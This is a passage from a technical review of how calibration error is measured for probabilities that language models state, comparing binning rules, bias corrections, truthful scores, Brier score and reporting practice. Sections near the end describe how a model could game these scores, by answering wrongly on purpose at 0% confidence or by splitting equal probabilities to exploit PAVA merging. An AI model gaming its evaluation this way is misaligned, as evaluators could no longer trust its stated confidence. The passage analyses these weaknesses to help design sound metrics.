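| PAVA-BC | 0.042 | 0.077 | 0.0517 | 0.0627 |
| Ten equal-mass bins | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.0521 | 0.0520 |

PAVA-BC comes between the other two methods on every measure. On the satellite images, its total error was 0.002 higher than PAVA's, but its average within-bin error was about 40% lower. On the insurance data, some of its frequencies fell from one bin to the next.

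The within-bin figures do not measure how precisely each method estimates the frequencies. The error within a bin is $\bar z_b(1-\bar z_b)$, which is 0.25 for a frequency of one half whether the bin holds 10 predictions or 10,000. Both datasets contain few positive cases, so most equal-mass bins probably have frequencies near zero and small errors for that reason alone. PAVA can put many of the predictions from those bins into a few large bins, so small bins with frequencies nearer one half count for more in the simple average. An evaluator judging whether a bin is large enough needs the standard error of its frequency, which depends on the number of answers in the bin.

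#### The test-based score

Matsubara and colleagues developed PAVA-BC for a new score, the test-based calibration error. For each prediction, a binomial test checks whether the outcomes in its bin are compatible with the predicted probability. The score is the percentage of predictions that the test rejects, normally at the 5% level. A gap of 0.01 between the predicted probability and the observed frequency can lead to a rejection near 0 or 1 but not near one half, because frequencies vary less by chance near 0 or 1.

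In a simulation with 6,000 test predictions, the score was 7% for a well-calibrated model and 96% for one trained on data with 50% positive cases but tested on data with 40%. The default size limits come from this simulation, where Matsubara and colleagues tried several ranges and judged that 5 to 20 bins separated the two models best.

When the minimum bin size was raised from 300 to 3,000, leaving at most two bins, the test rejected 92% of the well-calibrated model's predictions. The paper attributes this to poor estimates of the frequencies. A more direct cause is that predictions in a wide bin differ from one another, but the test compares them all with the same frequency. For example, if a bin covers predictions from 0.5 to 1 and its overall frequency is 0.7, the test will reject a prediction of 0.55 even if it is exactly right.

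The same problem makes the score rise with the sample size. With the default limits, the well-calibrated model scored 7% for 6,000 predictions and 19% for 60,000. The test has too little power in small samples. It rejected only 14% of the samples of 600 predictions from the miscalibrated model.

Distinct-value grouping removes the problem with wide bins, because all predictions in a group are the same. The test accepts or rejects each stated value as a whole. It rejects both of A's values, so A scores 100%. It rejects B's 0.95 but not its 0.90, where 172 right answers instead of the expected 180 could be due to chance, so B scores 50%. If PAVA first merges A's groups, the test accepts A's 0.90 and rejects its 0.95, and both models score 50%.

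The test-based score depends on how much evidence there is against a stated probability, as well as how far that probability is from the observed frequency. With enough answers, the test would reject a probability that is wrong by one percentage point, and the score would count it the same as one that is wrong by 30. The score is therefore a poor way to compare the size of calibration errors across question sets of different lengths.

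### Size limits and repeated values

By default, PAVA-BC limits each bin to 20% of the answers. In the models that Dai and Wang tested, the most common value covered more than a third of a model's answers on average. PAVA-BC must therefore either exceed its limit or put equal values in different bins.

The procedure for setting the bin edges determines which of these happens. After PAVA-BC forms its blocks, Matsubara and colleagues place each edge halfway between the last prediction of one block and the first prediction of the next. They then sort the predictions into the resulting intervals, each of which includes its lower edge. If both neighbouring predictions are 0.90, so is the edge, and every answer stated at 0.90 goes into an interval that starts there. If two edges fall at 0.90, the interval between them has zero width and is empty.

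Suppose model A's 400 answers go through this procedure, with a minimum of 20 and a maximum of 80 per block. Each group of 200 equal values normally gets at least one edge at its own value, so when the program sorts the answers into the final intervals, the 200 answers at 0.90 share one bin, the 200 at 0.95 share another, and the remaining bins are empty. This matches distinct-value grouping, but both bins are far above the maximum of 80.

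A bin can also end up with fewer answers than the minimum. Suppose a model states 0.80 for 5 answers and 0.90 for 395. The first block must hold at least 20 answers, so it includes some of those at 0.90. The next edge then falls between two answers at 0.90, which moves all the answers at 0.90 into a higher bin and leaves only the five at 0.80 in the first non-empty bin.

Credit scoring uses similar limits. *Optimal binning* (Navas-Palencia, 2020) lists the usual requirements for a good set of bins, including a separate bin for missing values and at least 5% of the observations in each bin, which equals PAVA-BC's minimum of $N/20$. The method can also enforce rising event rates and cap the size of bins that would dominate the result. But credit analysts choose bins mainly to separate high-risk from low-risk borrowers, and they impose monotone rates partly for legal and business reasons. An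 evaluator measuring calibration has no such reason to force the frequencies to rise or to break up a common value.

The separate bin for missing values would be useful in evaluations of language models. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, it would separate cut-off responses from answers in which the model actually stated complete certainty.

### How many answers a group needs

A minimum bin size set as a fixed share of the sample does not guarantee any particular precision. Five per cent is 20 answers in a test of 400 and about 3,600 in a test the size of Prophet Arena. If the true frequency is 0.9, the 95% margin of error with 20 answers is about 0.13, so 20 answers are too few to distinguish good calibration from an error of 10 percentage points.

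It is better to start from the margin $m$ that the evaluator wants. For a group of independent answers with a true frequency $p$, the usual normal approximation gives

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \le m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

| True frequency | Answers for a margin of 0.05 | Answers for a margin of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 385 | 97 |
| 0.70 | 323 | 81 |
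| 0.80 | 246 | 62 |
| 0.90 | 139 | 35 |
| 0.95 | 73 | 19 |

The smallest sample sizes in the table are too low. With 19 answers at a frequency of 0.95, the evaluator would expect about one wrong answer, and the normal approximation is poor for such small counts. Evaluators also do not know the true frequency in advance. Answers stated at 95% may be right only 70% of the time, which would make the margin about twice as wide as planned.

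Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, use a limit that holds for any true frequency and needs no approximation. A single group of about 150 answers is enough for a margin of 0.1 with 90% confidence. If the margin is to hold in all $B$ equal-mass bins at the same time with probability $1-\alpha$, their guarantee is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor N/B\rfloor - 1)}}.$$

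From this they suggest about 5 bins for 1,000 cases (with a margin of at most 0.12), 10 for 5,000 (0.08) and 22 for 20,000 (0.06). These bins hold 200, 500 and about 900 cases each, at least twice the 40 to 100 that are usual in tests of factual answers.

Gupta and Ramdas chose these numbers for recalibration, which replaces the model's output with the frequency in its bin. A user then relies on each frequency individually, so each one needs to be precise. A calibration score averages over many bins, so each can be noisier, provided the evaluator allows for sampling bias. The larger sizes are more appropriate when an evaluator wants to draw conclusions about particular stated values, for example that a model is overconfident when it states 95%.

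Their proof assumes that no two scores are equal, so they add a small amount of random noise to break any ties. For stated probabilities, this step is unnecessary and harmful, because it splits equal values at random. If the evaluator groups answers by stated value, the outcomes don't affect the grouping, so the ordinary margin of error applies to each group.

Small tests support few bins. A margin of 0.10 requires at least 97 forecasts per bin when the true frequency is one half, so KalshiBench's 300 forecasts would fill only three bins. Ten bins of 30 would have margins of up to 0.18. Questions that depend on the same event reduce precision further, so the evaluator should count independent events rather than forecasts when checking the minimum.

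### A rule for stated probabilities

These results suggest an adapted rule that keeps equal values together, merges small groups with their neighbours and sets no maximum size. This rule is an inference from the methods above, and none of the papers that introduced them proposed or tested it in this form.

The evaluator chooses a minimum group size before looking at the outcomes and starts with one group for each stated value. As long as any group is below the minimum, the evaluator merges the smallest group with the neighbour whose mean stated probability is closest. Missing probabilities stay in their own category.

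Suppose a model gives the following probabilities for 1,000 answers, and the minimum is 100:

| Stated probability | Answers | Final group | Size of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12 | 0.60–0.80 | 105 |
| 0.70 | 25 | 0.60–0.80 | 105 |
| 0.80 | 68 | 0.60–0.80 | 105 |
| 0.85 | 110 | 0.85 | 110 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 0.90 | 300 |
| 0.95 | 485 | 0.95 | 485 |

The 12 answers at 0.60 join the 25 at 0.70, and these 37 then join the 68 at 0.80. The other three values already have enough answers. PAVA-BC's maximum of 200 would split the groups at 0.90 and 0.95, but either split would add sampling bias without separating answers with different stated probabilities.

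Only the counts and the stated values determine the merges. If the outcomes influenced them, as in PAVA and the monotone sweep, the rule could remove the errors that the score is supposed to measure. If the observed frequency falls as the stated probability rises, the evaluator can still see the fall and test whether it is larger than chance would produce. Models A and B have 200 answers at each value, so their groups stay separate, and their ECEs are 0.08 and 0.04.

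A minimum bin size reduces the noise from rarely stated values. If a perfectly calibrated model stated each value as often as GPT-5.2 does on MMLU, merging the 168 answers with rare values into one bin would reduce its expected ECE from about 0.03 to about 0.013.

Merging can still hide errors among the rare values, and the risk grows with the range of the merged group. A group from 0.60 to 0.80 may combine underconfidence at one end with overconfidence at the other. In the example, the merged answers are about a tenth of the sample, so merging has a limited effect on the total score. In forecasting tests, where stated probabilities spread over the whole scale, merged groups could hold most of the data. The minimum group size would then matter about as much as the number of bins does now.

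## Scores that depend less on bins

Distinct-value grouping removes bin edges, but chance still raises the score, and the frequencies at rarely stated values are still unreliable. Several newer scores subtract the effect of chance or replace bins with comparisons between neighbouring answers, running totals or smooth functions. They measure different things, and they disagree about models A and B:

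| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE by distinct value | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| Bias-corrected RMS error | 0.078 | 0.033 |
| Rank-based error (square root) | 0.078 | 0.033 |
| Cumulative range | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.002 | 0.040 |

### Subtracting the effect of chance

When the score uses squared gaps, the evaluator can estimate how much chance adds and subtract it. Suppose a model states the value $s$ for $n_s$ answers, of which a share $\bar z_s$ are right. The corrected estimate that Kumar and colleagues use is

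$$\widehat{E}^2 = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\left[(\bar z_s - s)^2 - \frac{\bar z_s(1-\bar z_s)}{n_s - 1}\right].$$

The subtracted fraction is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the observed frequency, so the corrected score equals the true squared error on average. For model B, the correction lowers the squared error from 0.0016 to 0.0011.

This formula suits stated probabilities because it relies on repeated values and is unaffected by the order of tied answers. It divides by $n_s - 1$, so it is undefined for a value the model states only once, and the evaluator must decide whether to merge such values or leave them out. The estimate can also be negative, and often is for a well-calibrated model. A negative estimate has no real square root, and replacing it with zero brings back a little upward bias.

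Kumar and colleagues proved that, with the correction, the sample needed to estimate the squared error to within half its value grows with the square root of the number of distinct values, rather than in proportion to that number. The proof requires every value to have at least half the share it would have if all were equally common, but language models use some values far less often than that. They also propose a correction for ECE, which uses absolute gaps, but without a guarantee.

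### A confidence interval for the squared error

*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) adds a confidence interval. Its estimate multiplies together the two errors in each pair of answers in a bin. If the stated probabilities within each bin are all equal, the estimate reduces to the formula above.

The interval is hard to construct because the estimate's random variation depends on whether the model is calibrated. With a fixed number of groups, the variation shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for a calibrated model but only to $1/\sqrt N$ for a miscalibrated one. Sun and colleagues therefore start from the usual normal interval, exclude negative values, and add zero if the estimate is small enough to have come from a calibrated model. In their simulations, intervals from resampling contained the true error too rarely, especially when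 that error was small.

They also tested the probabilities that four open models stated for their answers to the 100 business ethics questions in MMLU. The ordinary ECE with 20 bins was 37.3% for Llama 2 7B, 13.9% for Llama 3 8B, 9.0% for Qwen3 8B and 7.2% for Qwen3 14B. Only Llama 2 was significantly miscalibrated. The lower scores are close to what chance can produce, since a perfectly calibrated model that divided 100 answers equally among five values near 0.85 would have an expected ECE of about 6%.

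However, a test this small can miss large errors. With bins of width $w$, the 95% interval includes zero if the squared estimate is below

$$\frac{1.645\,\sigma_0}{N\sqrt{w}}, \qquad \sigma_0^2 = 2\int p^2(1-p)^2\,dp.$$

For 100 questions and 20 bins over the whole scale, this allows a corrected RMS error of up to about 0.14.

The threshold is also too lenient for a model that states few values. The theory assumes that predictions cover the whole range, so the integral includes variation from bins that a language model leaves empty. If a calibrated model stated only 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the same calculation restricted to those values would give a threshold of about 0.07. The evaluator still chooses the number of bins, although the simulated intervals were mostly reliable across the numbers tested.

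### Comparing neighbouring answers

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, avoid choosing a number of bins. They sort the answers by stated probability and multiply the errors of each neighbouring pair:

$$\mathrm{rankECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\bigl(z_{(i)} - p_{(i)}\bigr)\bigl(z_{(i+1)} - p_{(i+1)}\bigr).$$

Two neighbours have almost the same stated probability, so their true gaps are almost equal. Their chance errors are independent, so multiplying their observed gaps gives, on average, roughly the square of the true gap. The score's average never exceeds the true squared error, and it is never more than $4B/N$ below the squared error that $B$ fixed bins would give with unlimited data.

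In simulations where the true frequency swung rapidly above and below the prediction, ten bins missed much of the error, and bins of about 20 predictions overestimated it. The rank-based score stayed close to the true value. It was also the most accurate overall for four sentiment classifiers tested on Amazon reviews. None of the tests used probabilities stated by a language model.

For such probabilities, how well the method works depends on ties. Chatterjee and Barber allow the evaluator either to order tied answers at random or to average over all possible orders. With a single random order, model A's squared score of 0.006 would have a standard deviation of about 0.004. For model B, the standard deviation would be nearly five times the score.

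Averaging removes this noise. It also compares every pair of answers with the same stated value, so the result is nearly the same as the bias-corrected error on distinct values. The rank-based score therefore adds little for common values, but it can also use a value stated only once, by comparing that answer with its neighbours.

### Adding up the differences

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, instead keep a running total of the errors, from the lowest stated probability to the highest:

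$$C_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(z_{(i)} - p_{(i)}\bigr), \qquad C_0 = 0.$$

One score is the largest absolute value of $C_k$, and another is its range, the maximum minus the minimum. The range equals the largest surplus or deficit of true claims over any stretch of the sorted list, divided by $N$.

For model A, the total rises to 0.04 over the answers with a stated probability of 0.90 and returns to zero over those at 0.95. For model B, it falls steadily to −0.04. The total has a range of 0.04 for both models, about twice the 0.021 expected from a calibrated model that states the same probabilities.

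The range equals the ECE by distinct value if all the errors are in the same direction. It can be much smaller if they alternate, because errors in opposite directions can still offset each other in the cumulative score, even though it has no bins. Suppose a model states ten values equally often, with gaps that alternate between +0.10 and −0.10. Its ECE is 0.10, but the range is 0.01.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that nobody can manipulate the score because it has no adjustable settings. But when several answers have the same stated probability, the score depends on the order in which they are added. Their method orders such ties at random, and their theorems assume that all predictions differ. Model A's range can be anywhere from 0.040 to 0.071 depending on that order. An evaluator can avoid this variation by recording the total only after the last answer at each stated value.

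### Smooth and kernel-based errors

The smooth calibration error multiplies each error by a weight $w(p)$ between −1 and 1 and uses the weights that give the largest average:

$$\max_{w}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(p_i)(z_i - p_i), \qquad |w(p) - w(q)| \le |p - q|.$$

Without the second condition, the weights could be +1 wherever there is a surplus and −1 wherever there is a deficit, and the score would equal the ECE by distinct value. The condition makes the weights at nearby probabilities similar, so nearby errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. Model A's two values are 0.05 apart, so their weights can differ by at most 0.05, and its score is 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002. Model B's errors have the same sign, so both can have full weight, and its score is 0.04.

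Researchers use the smooth score because ECE can jump when predictions change very slightly. If a model changes 0.90 to 0.9001 for half of its answers, distinct-value grouping splits one group into two, but the smooth score barely changes. Tied answers always have the same weight, so their order has no effect. Researchers still have to choose how quickly the weights may change with the stated probability. For language models, the usual limit gives answers at 0.90 and 0.95 almost the same weight, which hides that model A's answers at 0.95 are the less reliable ones.

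Kernel methods estimate the observed frequency at each probability by taking a weighted average over answers with nearby probabilities. The bandwidth sets how far away an answer can be and still count, much as bin width does. Some versions set the bandwidth automatically, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose it, but they still combine neighbouring values.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use separate data to reduce the upward bias. They divide the answers into parts and fit a recalibration function $\hat g$ on all but one part. They then use the remaining part to check whether the function has found the direction of each error:

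$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\hat g(p_i) - p_i\bigr)(z_i - p_i).$$

A wrong direction can only lower the expected score, so on average the estimate does not exceed the true ECE. The evaluator still has to choose the recalibration function and how to divide the data. If the model states only a few distinct values, $\hat g$ could be the observed frequency at the same value in the other parts, but nobody appears to have tested this.

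Berta and colleagues compared 17 methods of estimating ECE on classifiers with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true error. Most methods that used the same data for fitting and for measuring the error overestimated the ECE in 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets. Methods that used separate data did so in 13% to 34%. But the methods that used the same data for both steps were better at ranking models by ECE.

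### Why a constant can beat honest probabilities

Suppose 1,000 questions fall into ten equal groups, and a model's chance of being right is 0.50 in the first group, 0.55 in the next, and so on up to 0.95. If the model states these probabilities, it is perfectly calibrated. Another model with the same answers always states the average, 0.725. The table gives both models' expected scores with distinct-value grouping.

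| Stated probabilities | ECE | Typical RMS error | Squared sums, divided by $N^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true ten values | 0.033 | 0.042 | 0.00018 |
| Always 0.725 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.00018 |

The constant has a third of the ECE because all its answers are in one group. Even a slightly wrong constant, such as 0.73, would have an expected ECE of about 0.011. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that replacing all the stated probabilities with their average does not raise the ECE on any sample. The same is true of the smooth calibration error.

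A score is truthful if a model that knows the true probabilities cannot lower its expected score by stating anything else. Hartline and colleagues obtain truthful scores by squaring the total surplus or deficit $D_b$ in each bin without dividing by the bin's size:

$$U = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_b D_b^2, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b \frac{D_b^2}{n_b}.$$

Let $q_i$ be the true probability of claim $i$. If the outcomes are independent,

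$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_b\Bigl(\sum_{i\in b}(p_i - q_i)\Bigr)^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(1-q_i).$$

Honest probabilities make the first term zero. The second term comes from chance and does not depend on the stated probabilities or the bins, because the variances of independent outcomes add up to the same total however the evaluator groups them. Dividing by $n_b$, as the RMS error does, makes the second term depend on the bins and favours models whose answers fall into a few large groups.

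In the table's last column, the honest model and the constant have equal scores, so the constant no longer has an advantage. If the evaluator instead draws the questions at random, the constant scores slightly worse, at 0.00020, because the mix of easy and hard questions also varies.

Equal-mass bins all have the same $n_b$, so $U$ is the squared RMS error divided by the number of bins. Hartline and colleagues order ties at random to keep the bins equal. The squared score is then truthful for event forecasts, but its square root may not be.

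For models that are not calibrated, the score $U$ still depends on the bins. With distinct-value grouping, it is 0.0032 for A and 0.0008 for B. With one bin, A scores 0 and B scores 0.0016, so the ranking reverses, as it does with ECE. Hartline and colleagues also propose a version that needs no choice of bins. It divides the scale into two bins at a random point and averages $U$ over all possible points. But most of these points put 0.90 and 0.95 in the same bin, so A scores 0.00016 and B scores about ten times as much.

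### Bins that depend on the outcomes

The proof of truthfulness requires the evaluator to choose the bins without using the outcomes. The bins may depend on the stated probabilities, so equal-width bins, equal-mass bins and distinct-value grouping all qualify. PAVA and the monotone sweep do not qualify, because both use the outcomes to decide which answers share a bin.

A model could exploit PAVA. For example, suppose each of 200 claims has a 90% chance of being true. If the model states 0.90 for all of them, the expected squared sum is 200 × 0.09 = 18. If it states 0.88 for a random half and 0.92 for the rest, and each value has its own fixed bin, the expected total of the two squared sums rises to 26.

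With PAVA, the total falls to about 15. If the claims at 0.92 come true less often than those at 0.88, PAVA merges the two halves and removes the invented difference. If they come true more often, chance has moved the frequencies in the same direction as the stated probabilities, so the gaps are smaller on average. The model therefore gets a better score by stating different probabilities for equally likely claims.

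### Probabilities for a model's own answers

Tests of factual answers raise another problem, because a model can choose the claim as well as the probability. A model asked for the capital of Australia could answer "Paris" and state 0%. This answer is perfectly calibrated and adds no chance variation, so it gets a better score than an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right.

Lu and colleagues found the same weakness in classifiers, which can change their top choice, and corrected it by adding a small penalty for wrong answers:

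$$U_{\text{corrected}} = U + \frac{1}{N}\,(1 - \bar z).$$

For an honest model, the correction changes each answer's expected contribution from $q(1-q)/N^2$ to $(1-q^2)/N^2$. The corrected contribution is lowest when the model gives its most likely answer. In the example, before dividing by $N^2$, the correction raises the honest answer's contribution from 0.24 to 0.64 and the deliberate mistake's from 0 to 1.

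### Where the ranking guarantee applies

If two forecasters are calibrated and the first gives at least as much information as the second for every possible decision, the first's expected truthful score is no higher than the second's. For event forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's expected $U$ is its expected Brier score divided by $N$, so $U$ ranks calibrated forecasters in the same order as the Brier score.

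Lu and colleagues extend this guarantee to nearly calibrated models. Miscalibration increases the score, and the ranking still holds if the increase is smaller than the difference between the two models' losses after perfect recalibration. For the corrected score on a model's own answers, that loss is the error rate plus the Brier score.

Many language models are too badly calibrated for the guarantee to apply. If a model is overconfident by 40 percentage points in each of 25 equal-mass bins on a test of 2,500 questions, miscalibration adds 2,500 × 0.40² / 25 = 16 to $N$ times its score, but the losses in the guarantee can differ by at most 1.

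### Calibrated but useless

A constant forecast equal to a model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Suppose a model is right on 50% of hard questions and 90% of easy ones, with equal numbers of each. It is calibrated if it states 0.70 for every answer, and also if it states 0.50 for hard questions and 0.90 for easy ones. A user who checks every answer with a stated probability below 0.80 has to check all of them in the first case. In the second, the user checks only the hard half, and the answers accepted without checking are right 90% of the time.

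### Should the Brier score come first?

The Brier score distinguishes these two sets of probabilities, with 0.21 for the constant and 0.17 for the more informative probabilities. It needs no bins, smoothing or treatment of ties. For event forecasts it is also truthful, because stating the true probability always gives the lowest expected squared error. These are strong reasons to use it as the main score when models forecast the same events.

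The main objection to the Brier score is that it does not show whether the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right, because it combines calibration error with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Hartline and colleagues note that a calibrated forecaster's score need not approach zero, however large the sample. When a model is scored on its own answers, the Brier score also rewards accuracy, which is why model A has a better Brier score than model B despite its larger calibration error.

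The deliberate mistake described above also works against the Brier score, because a wrong answer stated at 0% has a squared error of zero. Adding the error rate, as in the loss behind the corrected truthful score, removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose but gives accuracy even more weight.

Another option is to score calibration separately from the ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A common score for that ability is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Stating the same probability for every answer gives a score of 0.5. Model B scores 0.56, but model A scores only 0.30 because its wrong answers tend to have higher stated probabilities than its right ones.

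AUROC does not measure calibration, since halving every stated probability would not change it. The badly calibrated probabilities that Matta and colleagues got from a Qwen model also had an AUROC of only 0.559, barely above the 0.5 that a constant probability would get. When the researchers replaced these probabilities with the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, the AUROC rose to 0.825 and the RMS calibration error fell from 0.778 to 0.251.

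## What an evaluation should report

The most useful thing an evaluator can publish is a table of the values the model stated, because readers can recalculate most calibration scores from it. Language models usually state only about 20 different values, so the table is short. The evaluator can also report one main score, the exact rule used to calculate it, and a few numbers that help readers interpret it.

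### A table of stated values

For each value, the table should give the number of answers, the number that were right, and the observed frequency with its confidence interval. A reader can use the counts to calculate the ECE and the RMS error under any binning rule that keeps equal values together, as well as the Brier score and AUROC. The counts also show how the answers are distributed across the values. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) gives a simpler measure, the number of non-empty bins, but this measure counts a bin with one prediction the same as a bin with 1,000.

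The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side fails near 100%. If a model is right on all 20 answers that it states at 0.95, that interval has no width. The Wilson interval avoids this. For $n$ answers with observed frequency $\bar z$, its 95% limits are

$$\frac{\bar z + \dfrac{1.92}{n} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\dfrac{\bar z(1-\bar z)}{n} + \dfrac{0.96}{n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{3.84}{n}}.$$

For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 0.84 to 1.

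Alongside the table, a file with one row per answer lets readers compare two models question by question, provided it identifies each question. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* also recommends keeping the full replies, which allows scoring errors to be corrected later. On one multiple-choice test, the scoring program read only the first character of each reply. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, measured accuracy fell by 72% to 88%, and rescoring the stored replies recovered nearly all of the loss.

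### The main score and its rule

The evaluator should choose the main score before seeing any results, since five binning rules and two kinds of gap already give ten scores to choose from. The description of the rule should be complete enough for someone else to get the same number from the same answers:

| Part of the rule | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | Absolute (ECE) | RMS error is usually larger on the same groups |
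| Groups | One for each stated value | Merging values can cancel errors |
| Minimum size | 100 answers; merge smaller groups with the nearest value | Small groups raise the score by chance |
| Bin edges, if any | 0, 0.1, …, 1; each bin includes its upper edge | The edge rule changes A's ECE from 0 to 0.08 |
| Ties in equal-mass bins | Average over 1,000 random orders | The order of the file can change the score |
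| No number in the reply | Leave out, and give the count | Entering 100% instead can dominate the score |
| Unusable number | Treat ranges and values above 100% as missing | Programs differ in what they accept |

Papers vary a lot in how precisely they describe their bins. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), which tests confidence in machine translation, describes sorting the predictions and dividing them into 10 bins, which could mean either equal-width or equal-mass bins. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) writes out its intervals, which shows which edge each bin includes. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) also specifies that empty bins add nothing to the score.

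When some replies lack a valid number, an evaluation should report the accuracy of the answers that enter the calibration score as well as the overall accuracy. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* reports accuracy for all replies, but calibration scores only for replies with a valid number. This is reasonable, but it can mislead a reader who combines the two. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies contain a number, with a mean stated probability of 0.80, and 675 of those 900 answers are right, along with 25 of the other 100. Accuracy on the answers with a number is 0.75, so the model is overconfident by 0.05 on them. Subtracting the overall accuracy of 0.70 from 0.80 would instead give 0.10.

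An evaluation should report the number of missing probabilities separately for each model and prompt. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, one wording of the question produced almost no readable probabilities from Mistral-7B on three of five datasets. An average over all the wordings would have been a moderate 60% to 70%, hiding this failure. If a program uses a fallback rule when it can't tell which number is the probability, the evaluator can check whether leaving out those answers changes the results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* reports that the results hardly changed without the 331 of 19,604 answers for which its program had used the first number between 0 and 1.

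### Numbers to print beside the main score

The signed gap, mean stated probability minus accuracy, shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which the ECE does not. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.214 for Laya, the model whose recalibration Khan and Misri tested, with 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins and with equal-mass bins. Laya's mean confidence was 0.553 and its accuracy 0.767, so it was underconfident, although the documentation published with it suggested overconfidence. It was underconfident in every occupied bin. Comparing the signed gap with the ECE by stated value also shows whether other bins could change the score.

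Readers also need the score that chance alone would produce. For a perfectly calibrated model that states value $s$ for $n_s$ of its $N$ answers, the expected ECE with one group per value is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_s \sqrt{\frac{2\,n_s\,s(1-s)}{\pi}}.$$

For any other rule, the evaluator can simulate the outcomes of a perfectly calibrated model, as Khan and Misri did. The report should give the average and the 95th percentile of the simulated scores.

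An evaluation should report the gap that chance alone would produce at its sample size. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, used a smooth curve instead of bins to test a well-calibrated model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model's average absolute gap was 0.0130 in samples of 500 patients and 0.0044 in samples of 32,000. Chance alone would have produced a gap of 0.0120 in the samples of 500. Without that figure, a reader of the smaller test would blame the model for an error that was mostly noise.

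The evaluator should also report the Brier score, as *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* does alongside its ECE. It should be accompanied by accuracy, which the Brier score partly reflects.

### Why ordinary resampling gives intervals that are too high

Many evaluators calculate confidence intervals by resampling. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) describes the usual method, which uses the range of the middle 95% of resampled scores as the interval. This works well for plain averages over answers, such as the Brier score, accuracy and the signed gap, but badly for a small ECE.

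The problem comes from taking absolute values. Suppose the true gap in a group is $e$ and its estimate $\hat e$ varies around $e$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the variation is normal, then

$$\mathbb{E}|\hat e| = \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-e^2/2\sigma^2} + e\left[2\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{e}{\sigma}\right) - 1\right],$$

where the first $e$ with an exponent is the base of natural logarithms and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In an example from Sadatsafavi and colleagues, the true gap is 0.010 and the estimates are right on average, yet their average absolute value is 0.025.

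Resampling inflates the score again, because each new sample adds its own chance error to that of the original. The resulting interval also almost never includes zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model, because an average of absolute gaps is almost always positive. *Calibration without Ground Truth*, which resamples a smooth calibration score, warns that its intervals may not contain the score itself.

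The method used to compute the interval can change the conclusion. Sun and colleagues measured an RMS calibration error of 4.52% for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. Ordinary resampling gave an interval from 2.97% to 11.30%, which suggests miscalibration. Their own method gave an interval from 0 to 8.27%, which includes zero.

The simulations by Sun and colleagues are a reason not to rely on resampling intervals for a nearly calibrated model. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) is more favourable, calling resampling robust and easy to use with different calibration estimates. It also recommends fitting the recalibration on one part of the data and measuring calibration on another, which avoids a different bias.

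An evaluator can correct the score inside each resample. One method from Sadatsafavi and colleagues shrinks all the estimated gaps by a common factor, chosen so that the formula above reproduces the observed average. For perfectly calibrated models in their simulations, this removed 52% to 66% of the false error, depending on the type of curve. Corrected scores can be exactly zero, so an interval can include zero, but nobody has tested how often these intervals contain the true value. More simply, an evaluator can report intervals for the observed frequencies and the signed gap, and compare the ECE with its simulated chance limit.

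### Comparing models

The evaluator should score all models by the same grouping rule and then test whether their ranking holds under a few other named rules. Khan and Misri did this with five rules. They also repeated their main comparison on the 1,028 of 1,065 questions where a second language model agreed with the answer key, and the errors changed by at most 0.005.

Each comparison also needs a paired interval for the difference between the two models' calibration scores. Such tests are rare, which Lane attributes to the difficulty of working out how the difference would vary by chance if the models were equally well calibrated.

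The evaluator should call one model better calibrated only if it has the lower score under every named rule and the interval for the main score excludes zero. Otherwise, the evaluator should report "not separated" and give the reason. This standard is strict, because a single rule that puts opposite errors in the same bin can prevent the better model from being called better. But if the report explains which rule gave a different result and why, readers can decide whether they care about errors at each stated value or only about the average over a wider range.

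Comparing many models makes some differences look significant by chance. Ten models form 45 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would find about two differences on average even if all the models were equally good. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With 45 tests, this correction would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/45, the next smallest below 0.05/44, and so on until one fails.

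### What changes for forecasts

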